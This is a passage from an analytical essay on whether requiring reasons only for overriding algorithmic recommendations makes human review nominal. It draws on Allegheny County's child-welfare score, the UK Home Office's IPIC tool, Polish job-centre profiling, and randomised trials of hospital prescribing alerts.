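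### Why accepting needs no form

These arguments could justify asking for reasons whether people accept or override a recommendation. To justify asking only those who override it, supporters need to show that accepting is different from overriding.

One argument is that overrides need a written explanation more than acceptances do, because the score already documents the reasons for accepting a recommendation. Allegheny's researchers tested the model on cases they had not used to build it, and then against hospital records. Children with the top score had hospital visits for physical assault at 17 times the rate of children with the lowest score. The county also stores every run of the algorithm, including more than 800 variables for each person. Anyone who later asks why the hotline investigated a flagged family can look up the score, the data behind it and the evidence that such scores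 predict harm. If a supervisor overrides the flag, the file doesn't explain why until the supervisor adds a reason.

Critics usually object that a validated score supports conclusions about a class of cases, not about the individual case. A supervisor may learn from it that nearly half of the families with similar records later had a child placed in care, but not whether this family will be among them. Supporters can answer that experience has the same limit. A supervisor who says "callers like this usually exaggerate" is also generalising from past cases, and nobody has tested that generalisation on 13,577 records, as researchers did with the second version of the model.

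This answer is fair but incomplete, given the county's own policy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the score is only "an additional piece of information" and should never override a worker's clinical judgment. If so, a supervisor who accepts a recommendation relies on both the score and their own view that nothing about this family makes the score misleading, but the stored data document only the score.

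Workload is the more practical argument. The hotline makes more than 80 decisions a day. Explaining all of them, at ten minutes each, would take over 13 hours of staff time a day, much of it spent on cases that nobody disputes. Staff would probably start pasting in the same sentence, and the useful explanations would be harder to find.

That is a good reason not to require a written explanation for every referral, but a weaker reason to exempt acceptances of high-risk flags. About 24 percent of referrals met the high-risk criteria in 2019, which would be about 19 of the 80 received each day. If supervisors overrode 39 percent of those, they would write seven or eight explanations a day, taking about 75 minutes. Explaining the other eleven or twelve as well would add about two hours a day across the whole office. That would be far from overwhelming, though an agency might reasonably decide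 that it can't spare the time.

A better defence of Allegheny's rule is that the supervisor's two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a supervisor wrongly accepts a recommendation to investigate, an investigator who has not seen the score visits the home and can close the matter. If the supervisor wrongly screens the referral out, nobody looks again unless someone makes another report, so it makes sense to take more care over that decision. Dare and Gambrill rely on this when they argue that a high score leads to further inquiry and not directly to punishment.

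The defence has limits. An investigation is itself a burden on a family, as the ethics review admits. The argument also applies to any decision to screen out, whatever the algorithm recommended, so it would require a reason for screening out a child with a score of 12 too. It doesn't carry over to a court where accepting a recommendation keeps someone in jail, or to an immigration office where accepting one leads to enforcement. In those places, accepting the recommendation may be the decision that most needs a second look, and a score in the file doesn't show that anyone reviewed it.

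## The case that one-sided burdens make human review nominal

Critics of one-sided burdens argue that agencies have people check an algorithm's recommendations because some of them will be wrong. Reviewers usually stop a wrong recommendation by overriding it, and a one-sided burden makes overriding harder. A reviewer who misses the mistake, or who notices it and lets it go as some of Allegheny's staff said they did, simply accepts the recommendation, and the file looks the same as it would after a correct acceptance. Managers see staff agreeing with the tool nearly every time, conclude that it is accurate, and have no reason to look further.

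If the critics are right, a tool appears to perform better the more the burden discourages reviewers from correcting its errors. But the argument has several steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool is a useful test case because its burden is one-sided and the government has answered its critics in some detail.

### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

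IPIC searches the records of people subject to immigration control and suggests what officials might do next about them. It uses "business rules", which the Home Office developed itself and which don't involve machine learning. Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions. According to the Home Office's account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, managers narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the tool lists the results in order of priority. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* reports ten criteria for filtering people, including location, and says officials can also filter by nationality.

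An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the choice | The suggested action is appropriate | The suggested action is not appropriate |
| Must the official explain it? | No | Yes |
| Time to change the choice later | Shorter | Longer |

The time limits could encourage either rejecting or accepting recommendations. Officials have longer to undo a rejection than an acceptance, so an unsure official might feel safer rejecting. But an official who learns something new a little later may be too late to withdraw an acceptance and still have time to withdraw a rejection, so late changes of mind would mostly turn rejections into acceptances. Privacy International calls both the time limits and the required explanation "design nudges" towards accepting, but the description fits the required explanation better.

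Accepting a recommendation also takes work. The Home Office says that an accepted action doesn't happen until a member of staff also adds it to the main casework system. If that takes longer than typing a sentence to reject the recommendation, an official who only wants to clear the day's list might prefer to reject. This would depend largely on whether the official who accepts the recommendation also has to enter the action, and on whether managers give as much credit for a rejected case as for one that moves forward. Still, an official can add an action to the system without justifying it, so this extra work does little to expose a careless acceptance.

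Wrongly accepting a recommendation could have serious consequences. Privacy International says that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal from the country, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments. Training materials it obtained also mention bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens apply to stay in the UK after Brexit.

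### The Home Office's answer

During a dispute over a freedom of information request, the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff decide whether to accept them. The department said it encourages staff to reject any that seem inappropriate and has no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that a person reviews the recommendation whenever a decision would affect an irregular migrant. In its view, IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and does not profile anyone.

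The department also says that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and denies that the tool recommends granting or refusing anyone's application or bail. It told the ICO that it doesn't use IPIC's rules for visa applications, permission to stay, removal directions, or decisions about bail and bail conditions.

This is a reasonable defence if the tool only puts files in order. A caseworker who opens the wrong file can close it, so such a tool needs less checking than one that recommends deporting someone. But the Home Office also told the ICO that accepting a recommendation means the immigration action "is appropriate", which an official can't judge without forming some view of the person's case.

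The references to bail conditions in the training materials leave it unclear whether IPIC suggests what a person's conditions should be or only that somebody look at them. If it only suggests a look, the person's protection depends on how carefully the next official does it. If that official assumes that a colleague has already considered the case, neither of them will have reviewed it properly.

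The absence of targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations also does not rule out Privacy International's concern about casework targets. An office that expects staff to finish a certain number of cases each week favours whichever choice is quicker, even if it states no preference. Similarly, telling staff to reject bad recommendations is good evidence of the department's policy but weak evidence of what staff do when they have a backlog.

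### The regulator's response

In November 2024 the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, including its statement that the tool doesn't make automated decisions. But the dispute was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its impact assessment and user guides. The ICO read those parts and decided that the Home Office could withhold them, because publishing them would be likely to help people evade immigration controls. It did not rule on whether officials' review of recommendations satisfied data protection law.

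Privacy International raised that question in its August 2025 complaint. Among other claims, it alleges that human review is inadequate and that the Home Office may in some cases be making decisions solely by automated means, in breach of Article 22(1) of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation. It wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using IPIC and a second tool to process personal data, or at least to make that processing lawful.

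Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports an investigation in its headline but doesn't quote the regulator. Privacy International's page about the case lists no ruling. An earlier complaint from the group led the ICO to formally warn the Home Office over its GPS tagging of migrants, after finding that the department had failed to assess how intrusive continuous tracking would be. That finding is weak evidence of how the regulator will judge IPIC, because the earlier case concerned the collection of location data and this part of the new one concerns how officials review recommendations.

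### Mistakes that an override can't fix

The second tool in the complaint shows that one-sided burdens are only part of the problem with human review. The Home Office uses the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool in quarterly reviews of people who wear GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. The tool recommends whether someone should keep the tag or move to a device that isn't attached to the body but prompts them for biometric checks several times a day. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

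Reviewers can accept or reject the recommendation, which typically means choosing between the two devices, but Privacy International says they have no broader discretion. The tool also produces a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag, and Privacy International says this seems to happen without meaningful human involvement. If so, a reviewer could reject every bad recommendation and still leave a wrong harm score in place. Letting reviewers reject recommendations without an explanation would not correct the score.

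A reviewer may also have no way of noticing a mistake. Privacy International says that an unpublished policy seems to count any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions. Suppose a tag loses its signal for a weekend and the tool recommends keeping the person tagged because of poor compliance. The reviewer would see a breach on the record and have no obvious reason to disagree.

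Staff can also stop some mistakes without overriding a recommendation. An IPIC user could accept a recommendation, then reconsider and never add the action to the casework system. Someone could correct an out-of-date record before the tool uses it to make a recommendation. Neither would count as a rejection, so a low rejection rate might understate how many mistakes staff catch.

### What an acceptance leaves behind

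Software can easily store who accepted a recommendation and when, but that record doesn't show if the acceptance was wrong. A manager can more readily dispute a rejection, because the official has to explain it and the manager can disagree with the explanation, while an acceptance comes with none.

People affected by a mistake may expose it later by complaining or going to court. They are less likely to expose a fault in IPIC because, according to Privacy International, the Home Office tells them nothing about how it uses the tool in their cases. A person might successfully challenge a detention without anyone learning that a bad recommendation had started it. The Home Office would then record a lost case but not an IPIC error.

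Some recommendations are almost certainly wrong, because immigration records contain mistakes. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Even a sensible rule will recommend the wrong action for someone whose status is wrong in the database. An official who checks the recommendation against the same database will find it consistent with the record.

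The Home Office told the person who made the information request that it checks all data and business rules every year, using a random sample of data from a feature or rule. That could uncover a badly written rule or a faulty source of data. It wouldn't reveal how often officials accept recommendations they should reject, unless the people doing the check also decided individual cases afresh.

### Do managers mistake agreement for accuracy?

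This step has the least support in the IPIC case. Neither Privacy International's summary of the complaint nor the Home Office's account to the ICO gives an acceptance rate, so officials could be rejecting a third of the recommendations they see. The Home Office has also defended IPIC by saying that staff are free to disagree with it, not that they rarely do.

The evidence from Allegheny is somewhat better. The county evidently wanted more agreement with its model, since it considered stronger nudges. But it had also tested the model against what later happened to children, so it was not relying on agreement alone to judge accuracy.

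If the Home Office did publish a high acceptance rate for IPIC, its meaning would depend on how selective the list was. A rule that starts with the widest possible pool should pick up many people for whom the action is unsuitable, and officials ought to reject a good number of them. A 98 percent acceptance rate would then be alarming, though less so if managers' filters had already removed most of the unsuitable cases.

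### Poland's job centres

From 2014 until 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. A clerk asked a set of questions and entered the answers, the computer calculated a profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied the scheme, and clerks reportedly changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

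Whatever the cause, a rate that low limits how many mistakes the clerks could have corrected. Suppose the tool gave 10 percent of people the wrong profile. Even if every change the clerks made was right, they corrected less than a tenth of the mistakes. They could have corrected half only if the tool was wrong less than 2 percent of the time, and a short questionnaire about someone's job prospects is unlikely to be that accurate.

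The Polish figure is therefore quite good evidence of nominal review. But clerks entered the answers, so a clerk who expected the computer to misclassify someone could have changed an answer slightly to get a different profile, and nobody would have counted this as an override. If this happened often, clerks had more influence than the override rate suggests, though the agency couldn't have learned much from it.

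It is much weaker evidence that an override burden was responsible. Clerks reportedly gave lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and confidence in the computer's objectivity as reasons for not changing profiles. Fear of supervisors is an override burden because it arises when clerks disagree with the profile. Lack of time is more ambiguous. A rushed clerk may never study the jobseeker's circumstances closely enough to doubt the profile, and would then accept it even if changing it took a single click.

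A clerk who thinks the computer is almost always right will seldom see a reason to override it, even when overriding takes no extra effort. Poor training can also make overrides rare, because clerks who don't know how the computer uses each answer will find it hard to tell a wrong profile from one that is surprising but correct.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The dispute over IPIC is about whether officials catch the tool's mistakes and whether having to explain rejecting its recommendations stops them from catching more. The Home Office could be wrong about the first question and right about the second.

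To answer the first, someone has to check the accepted recommendations for errors. Suppose IPIC makes 10,000 recommendations in a year and officials reject 200, 150 of them correctly. Independent auditors then take a random sample of 300 acceptances and decide those cases again. These invented results show how much the audit could matter.

| Wrong acceptances in the sample of 300 | Estimated wrong acceptances in the year | Share of all wrong recommendations that officials rejected |
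|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 82% |
| 24 | 784 | 16% |

The rejection rate is 2 percent in both rows.

A sample of 300 is large enough to show that review is failing but too small to show that it works. If auditors find 24 errors, officials probably caught between 12 and 23 percent of mistakes, which is poor even at the top of that range. If auditors find only one error, there could still have been as many as 180 wrong acceptances over the year, and officials might have caught fewer than half of the mistakes. The Home Office would therefore need a larger audit to show that review works than Privacy International would need to show that it is failing.

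The auditors shouldn't know what IPIC recommended or what the official chose, or they may defer to both. They also need information from outside the database, such as the person's own documents, or they will repeat any mistake that began with a wrong record. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what makes an acceptance wrong. A fair standard would be that the action was inappropriate given what the official could have found out at the time, since some reasonable decisions turn out badly.

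Answering the second question requires comparing officials who have to explain their rejections with officials who don't. The Home Office could drop the requirement for some randomly chosen teams for a few months and audit decisions in every team. If the teams without it rejected more recommendations and the extra rejections were mostly right, the requirement had been preventing corrections. If the extra rejections were mostly wrong, it had been preventing mistaken rejections, as its supporters hope. If nothing changed, any mistakes that officials were missing would more likely be due to workload, training or trust in the tool.

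In the meantime, evidence that is easier to collect would help, such as the time officials spend on each acceptance. If the median were ten seconds, officials would probably not be reading long immigration files carefully, although some recommendations are simple enough to accept quickly. Rejection rates for each business rule would show whether officials tell good rules from bad ones or accept recommendations from every rule at the same rate.

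The Home Office could publish most of this without revealing how it selects people. It persuaded the regulator that detailed selection criteria could help someone stay off the list, but an overall error rate among accepted recommendations would not.

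## The view that required reasons change little, and what hospital alerts show

Supporters and critics of one-sided burdens disagree about whether they stop bad overrides or good ones, but both assume that the burdens reduce overrides. A third view is that a required reason stops few overrides of either kind, because people who disagree with a recommendation override it anyway. On this view, giving a reason becomes a formality that people complete faster with practice.

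This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic when the burden is tiny. A doctor who is 95 percent sure that a warning doesn't apply will readily spend three seconds picking a reason from a menu.

Hospitals are a good place to test this view, because researchers there have randomly assigned clinicians to different versions of the same alert.

### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record. Suppose the patient takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the doctor orders an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, so the software has a rule that triggers a warning. The recommendation is to cancel or change the order, and a doctor who goes ahead has overridden it.

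A *passive alert* only displays a warning. A soft stop opens a pop-up window that the doctor must dismiss, sometimes by giving a reason, and a hard stop blocks the order. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports that hard stops are rare even for severe drug interactions.

A doctor has usually decided what to prescribe before a drug alert appears. A supervisor at a child welfare hotline sees the score before deciding, so the score can shape the supervisor's opinion. The drug alert has to change an opinion the doctor already holds, and that alone makes high override rates less surprising.

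Accepting a warning can also be more work than overriding it. The doctor has to cancel the order, think of another drug and check its dose, while overriding may take one click. Some hospitals add a button that makes the usual correction, such as a lower dose. Without one, requiring a reason may only narrow the difference in effort.

### Two alerts in Philadelphia

The most direct test of the third view was a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory drugs. Its registry entry, the University of Pennsylvania's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, states the hypothesis that prescribers who had to pause and enter a reason for overriding the alert would be significantly less likely to order the combination.

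*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to an alert that required a response or to a passive one, and followed them from August 2006 to December 2007. Clinicians who had to respond gave up the drug after 25 percent of alerts (114 of 464), no more often than those who saw the passive alert, who gave it up after 28 percent (154 of 560).

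In the trial, requiring a response might have helped a little, but it almost certainly didn't change prescribing dramatically. After adjustment, the odds of going ahead were 22 percent higher with the required response, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 31 percent lower to more than twice as high. At the favourable end of that range, clinicians would have gone ahead roughly 65 percent of the time instead of 72 or 73.

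Clinicians had little chance to grow tired of this alert, which appeared about 1,000 times in more than 16 months, or roughly once for every two clinicians. If they dismissed it out of habit, they had picked up the habit from other alerts.

The same group tested a much harsher alert for a different pair of drugs, warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the alert as "nearly" a hard stop. Its text described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To override it, a clinician usually had to phone the hospital pharmacy. The screen offered one exemption, for preventing one type of pneumonia, and clinicians used it for seven alerts. Clinicians in the comparison group got no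 such alert, but pharmacists phoned them about the risk, as they had before the trial.

This time the difference was large. Clinicians with the new alert did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57 percent of alerts. In the comparison group, the same was true for 13.5 percent of the orders that would have set off an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

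The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny half the clinicians such a promising alert. Penn Medicine reported that the same board stopped the trial after six months because four patients' treatment had been delayed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get preventive treatment with it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

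Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 went without a drug they needed. The researchers had not established how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

These results suggest that clinicians ignore a small burden and give way to a large one. But showing any on-screen warning may account for part of the 57 percent, since even the passive painkiller alert got 28 percent. The antibiotic alert was also more strongly worded, and clinicians may have found it easier to do without that antibiotic than without a painkiller. The phone call was probably the main reason for the difference, but the two trials don't isolate its effect.

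### Evidence from other hospitals

Results from two trials at one university may not be typical. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts, published between 2007 and 2017. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescription changed. They left out hard stops because they wanted to know what prescribers did when free to choose.

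Prescribers were least likely to accept alerts in the standard design, a pop-up that interrupts them. Hospitals had tried marking alerts by level of risk, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason to override, but none of these appeared to raise acceptance. Only tailoring alerts to clinical roles appeared to do so, for example by sending alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function to a pharmacist, who could advise the prescriber.

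The review compares different hospitals, and a hospital might start requiring reasons because its doctors ignore alerts, which would hide any benefit of the requirement. The case for role tailoring also rests on few studies. Only 22 measured acceptance in a comparable way, and four of those sent alerts to pharmacists.

A pharmacist might do better than a pop-up because the pharmacist can discard alerts that don't matter and explain the ones that do. Hussain and colleagues also suggest that etiquette matters when giving advice. But pharmacists were already phoning clinicians in the comparison group of the Philadelphia antibiotic trial, where only 13.5 percent of orders had the desired result. The ten-minute limit may partly explain the low figure, because a clinician who took a pharmacist's advice an hour later would have counted as ignoring it.

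Wright and colleagues collected every drug interaction alert from ten American healthcare organisations during 2016. Clinicians overrode 91 percent of the roughly 3.1 million alerts. Two of the organisations required a reason for every override, and clinicians there overrode 93 percent and 90 percent of alerts. At the other eight, where reasons were optional, the combined rate was also 90 percent.

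The third view would predict this, although rates at the eight organisations ranged from 65 to 95 percent. The organisations used different software and different lists of interactions, and these differences could have hidden an effect of the required reason, though it would have to be fairly small to be hidden so completely.

### What clinicians write

A required reason could be useful even if it left prescribing unchanged. Wright and colleagues list several purposes hospitals have for collecting reasons. A reason can show that the doctor knew about the risk, which may matter in a malpractice case. It can save a pharmacist from phoning to check the order, and it can help the hospital find alerts that don't work. All of these purposes depend on doctors giving their actual reasons.

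The reasons doctors can choose from when they override a drug-interaction alert often don't fit the alert. The ten organisations offered 177 different reasons in total, and the number at each ranged from three to 100. Half of the 177 had nothing to do with drug interactions, because many organisations used one menu for every kind of medication alert. A doctor dismissing a warning about two drugs could select "Patient is NOT pregnant" or an explanation about an allergy. Doctors chose such irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times in the year.

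In 78 percent of the overrides for which doctors gave a reason, they said that they would monitor the patient, that the interaction was not clinically significant, or that the benefit outweighed the risk. These are all legitimate medical reasons, but a doctor who had not read the warning could also give them.

Doctors chose the promise to monitor most often of the three, in nearly 800,000 overrides. It doesn't commit them to anything, because ordering a blood test is usually a separate task that they have to remember after the alert has gone. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36 percent of the cases where doctors had promised it.

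Other reasons pass the decision to someone else. For instance, a doctor could choose "defer to pharmacist", but the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist. Someone reading the record might reasonably conclude that a second person had checked the order when nobody had.

Two hospitals in Riyadh formally required doctors to explain why they overrode a medication alert, but the menu of reasons let them avoid doing so. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied 4.4 million alerts issued there between June 2015 and December 2017. All were soft stops, which doctors could override by choosing an entry from the menu, and they overrode 95 percent. In 38 percent of overrides, doctors chose an entry stating that they had selected no reason. In another 43 percent they chose "Physician Approved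 Override", which is true of every override. About four-fifths of the overrides therefore came with no explanation.

After using the menu, doctors could type a reason in their own words. They did so for 13,461 overrides, and in 68 percent of these they entered meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Because doctors typed reasons for less than half a percent of overrides, the menu choices are better evidence of how they treated the requirement. An empty reason also doesn't make an override wrong, and pharmacists judged most of a small sample of these overrides appropriate.

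American hospitals have had similar trouble with free text. Wright and colleagues cite earlier findings that doctors who have to type something often enter a space or random letters. The researchers chose not to collect typed reasons, partly because in their experience the entries could contain confidential patient information and sometimes passwords.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* develops when so many alerts are irrelevant that people get used to overriding them. Psychologists first studied this kind of problem in aviation and nuclear power. Hussain and colleagues mention that before a plane crash in 1997, air traffic controllers had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it often gave false warnings.

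Conditions at the Riyadh hospitals favored it. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Including outpatients, the two hospitals had about 4,700 alerts a day. If each took ten seconds to read and dismiss, staff would together have spent 13 hours a day on them. Four-fifths of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several at once.

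Doctors overrode 97 percent of drug interaction alerts, 64 percent of egg allergy alerts, and 49 percent of alerts in a category called "new drug allergy". They had to pick a reason in every case, so that requirement doesn't explain why the rates differed.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that a few bad alerts can cause a large share of overrides. The Mayo Clinic had about 1,500 interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, not counting those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95 percent of the time and the rest about 75 percent of the time.

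One of the eleven alerts reminded doctors to check which medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared when a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished it, so the doctor often could do nothing useful except dismiss the alert. Another was meant to ensure that patients with infections were properly isolated, and overrides of it rose sharply around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Requiring better reasons for overrides would not have fixed either alert.

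Some hospitals reduce alert fatigue by switching alerts off where they do little good. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert at Sanford Health, an American health system, for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The alert removes the drug by default and offers a suitable replacement. In April 2023, Sanford stopped showing it in surgical areas, where patients take these drugs only briefly.

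Alert fatigue makes a required reason less effective in two ways. People stop reading the alerts, so they have no considered disagreement to explain. They also learn which menu entry closes the window fastest, so giving a reason becomes less of a burden with repetition.

### A reason that colleagues could read

The best evidence against the third view comes from a trial on antibiotic prescribing, published in 2016. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, even though viruses cause most cases and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging this, including one called "accountable justification".

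According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, an alert summarised the medical guideline when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one. The doctor could cancel the order without explanation, but to go ahead had to tick a box and write a reason, with no ready-made answers to choose from. The reason went into the patient's medical record, where other clinicians could read it. If the doctor left the space blank, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

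*Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the results of the 18-month trial, which involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Unneeded prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, but it fell significantly more among clinicians who had to justify themselves. By the end, they prescribed an antibiotic at 6.1 percent of the visits where guidelines advised against one, compared with 14.2 percent in the control group.

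Typing effort can't easily explain this, since a doctor could leave the space blank and still prescribe. But the doctor couldn't avoid a visible entry in the record, either a reason that colleagues might find weak or a statement that there was no reason. Meeker's team had expected concern about reputation to change what doctors prescribed, and the design supports that explanation. It also suggests that doctors had written some of these prescriptions for reasons they didn't want to record, such as a patient's insistence.

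The effect faded after the alert was removed. A year later, the justification group's rate had risen to 10.2 percent while the control group's had fallen to 11.8 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Doctors seem mostly to have been responding to the alert itself, since more of the improvement should have lasted if writing reasons had changed how they thought about antibiotics. A second group, who received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers, still had a significantly lower rate than the control group.

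Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same alert in a smaller trial of 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, as preparation for the main trial. The odds of an unneeded antibiotic were almost identical with and without the justification (odds ratio 0.98), but the confidence interval of 0.42 to 2.29 was too wide to rule out a large benefit or serious harm.

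The alert also had little left to improve. In the Chicago clinic, unneeded prescribing fell from 24.7 percent of visits to 5.2 percent across all groups, including clinicians with no intervention. The clinicians with no intervention knew that researchers were watching them, and they worked alongside colleagues who had the alert. This pilot is therefore weak evidence against accountable justification. Doctors could in theory have avoided the alert by recording a different diagnosis, but Persell and colleagues found no sign of this.

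Requiring a justification did less well with opioid painkillers. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 22,616 patients with new pain who had not received an opioid in the past year, at 48 primary care practices in Pennsylvania and Utah. Every practice had an alert with a short guideline, and some also required doctors to write a justification that would be visible in the patient's record. Doctors prescribed an opioid to 3.6 percent of patients at practices that added only this requirement and 4.2 percent at control practices. After adjustment for differences between practices, the effect of requiring a justification was not statistically significant.

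The committees in charge of the record systems asked Kraemer and colleagues to leave out one part of the antibiotic design, the statement entered when a doctor gave no justification. A doctor who wrote nothing therefore had no embarrassing note on record. This could explain the weaker result, but so could chance. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.18, so the requirement might have cut the odds of opioid prescribing by about half or slightly increased them.

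Once the alert appeared, clinicians in all groups combined went ahead with the opioid 88 percent of the time. There were only 447 recorded instances among 525 clinicians, so, as in Philadelphia, fatigue with this one alert can't explain the high rate.

The opioid trial also tested emails comparing doctors with their peers, and Kraemer and colleagues report that these reduced prescribing. The figures are less convincing than they first appear, because the practices assigned to receive the emails already had about 40 percent lower odds of prescribing before the first email went out. Doctors might have changed their behaviour because they knew the emails were coming, but the practices may have been different from the start.

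### Forecasters who had to explain a change

Outside medicine, Paul Goodwin tested the effect of requiring people to give reasons when they adjust statistical forecasts. Companies often have a computer predict next month's sales and let an employee change the prediction. The employee may know something useful, such as a coming promotion, but Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) notes that people also make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts.

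People may adjust statistical forecasts unnecessarily partly because they see patterns in random ups and downs in past sales, which the statistical method deliberately ignores. Goodwin's section of the review *Forecasting* (2020) summarises his own finding that requiring people to document their reasons can reduce unnecessary adjustments. In a different experiment, guidance on when to adjust had no such benefit. Explaining the method behind the forecast helped when sales followed a simple pattern.

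This supports the view that burdens discipline judgment, because people mostly dropped changes they had no good reason to make. Goodwin warns that the evidence on adjustments comes largely from laboratories. People in an experiment haven't already dismissed thousands of forecasts that day, and they aren't responsible for next month's stock.

Forecasters and doctors also override for different reasons. A forecaster who raises a forecast because the line "looks too flat" may be unable to give a reason, while a doctor who overrides a drug warning nearly always can, even if it's only that the patient will have a blood test. Requiring a reason should work best when people would otherwise override without having one.

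### What might separate the successes from the failures

In the first two rows of this table a higher figure is better, and in the other three a lower one is.

| Trial | What overriding took | What the researchers counted | With the requirement | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and painkillers (Strom and colleagues) | A response on the screen | Alerts after which clinicians gave up the drug | 25% | 28% |
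| Warfarin and an antibiotic (Strom and Schinnar) | Usually a phone call to the pharmacy | Alerts, or orders that would have caused one, after which clinicians held off for ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
| Antibiotics, main trial (CIDRAP) | A written reason, or a note that there was none | Visits that led to an unneeded antibiotic | 6.1% | 14.2% |
| Antibiotics, Chicago pilot (Persell and colleagues) | The same | The same | 4.7% | 5.9% |
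| Opioids (Kraemer and colleagues) | A written reason | Patients who received an opioid | 3.6% | 4.2% |

Requiring a reason seems to help more when colleagues will read it, since a doctor who expects no reader has no incentive to write a good one. The main antibiotic trial put the reason where colleagues would see it, and also let them see when no reason was given. Reasons chosen from a menu in hospitals rarely have such readers. Wright and colleagues point out that other users often can't see override reasons, and that the reasons rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital.

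But the opioid justifications were also visible to others, so visibility may not be enough to make required reasons effective. The guideline against antibiotics for a cold is clear, and a doctor who ignores it has little defence. Decisions about pain are harder for a colleague to second-guess. "Severe pain, other drugs failed" is an acceptable reason for an opioid in many cases, and a doctor can write it in a few seconds without embarrassment.

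A required phone call delays the doctor longer than a menu does, and the doctor can't get through it by typing nonsense. It also changes more decisions, as the Philadelphia trial showed, but it affects good decisions as well as bad ones, because a doctor with a good reason to prescribe has to wait on the phone like everyone else. A written reason is at least easier to give when the doctor has a good one.

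Frequency matters for both. A hospital could not ask doctors for 4,700 thoughtful paragraphs a day or staff a pharmacy to take 4,700 calls. The antibiotic alert appeared only for certain diagnoses, and the Chicago version excluded patients whose chronic illnesses made the guideline a poor fit, so most doctors who saw it were doing something the guideline clearly advised against. Rarity alone isn't enough, though, because the Philadelphia painkiller alert and the opioid alert were also rare.

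People also look for the easiest option. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, with orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. The doctor could accept, choose a reason for overriding, or click "remind me next visit", which required no explanation. The alert was a soft stop, since doctors could dismiss it without anyone's approval, although Samal and colleagues call it a hard stop.

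Doctors overrode 60 percent of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 15 percent. They postponed one in ten of those again at a later visit. Some may have been too busy, and others may have found it easier to choose a reminder than to give a reason. One doctor complained in the comment box about an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

Pressure to get past an alert can also lead doctors to accept its recommendation carelessly. In four cases, doctors appear to have signed one of the kidney alert's drug orders by mistake. Anyone judging the alert by its override rate would count these orders as successes. One patient discovered the error when they saw a medicine they had never taken listed in a visit summary.

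### An override may not be the end

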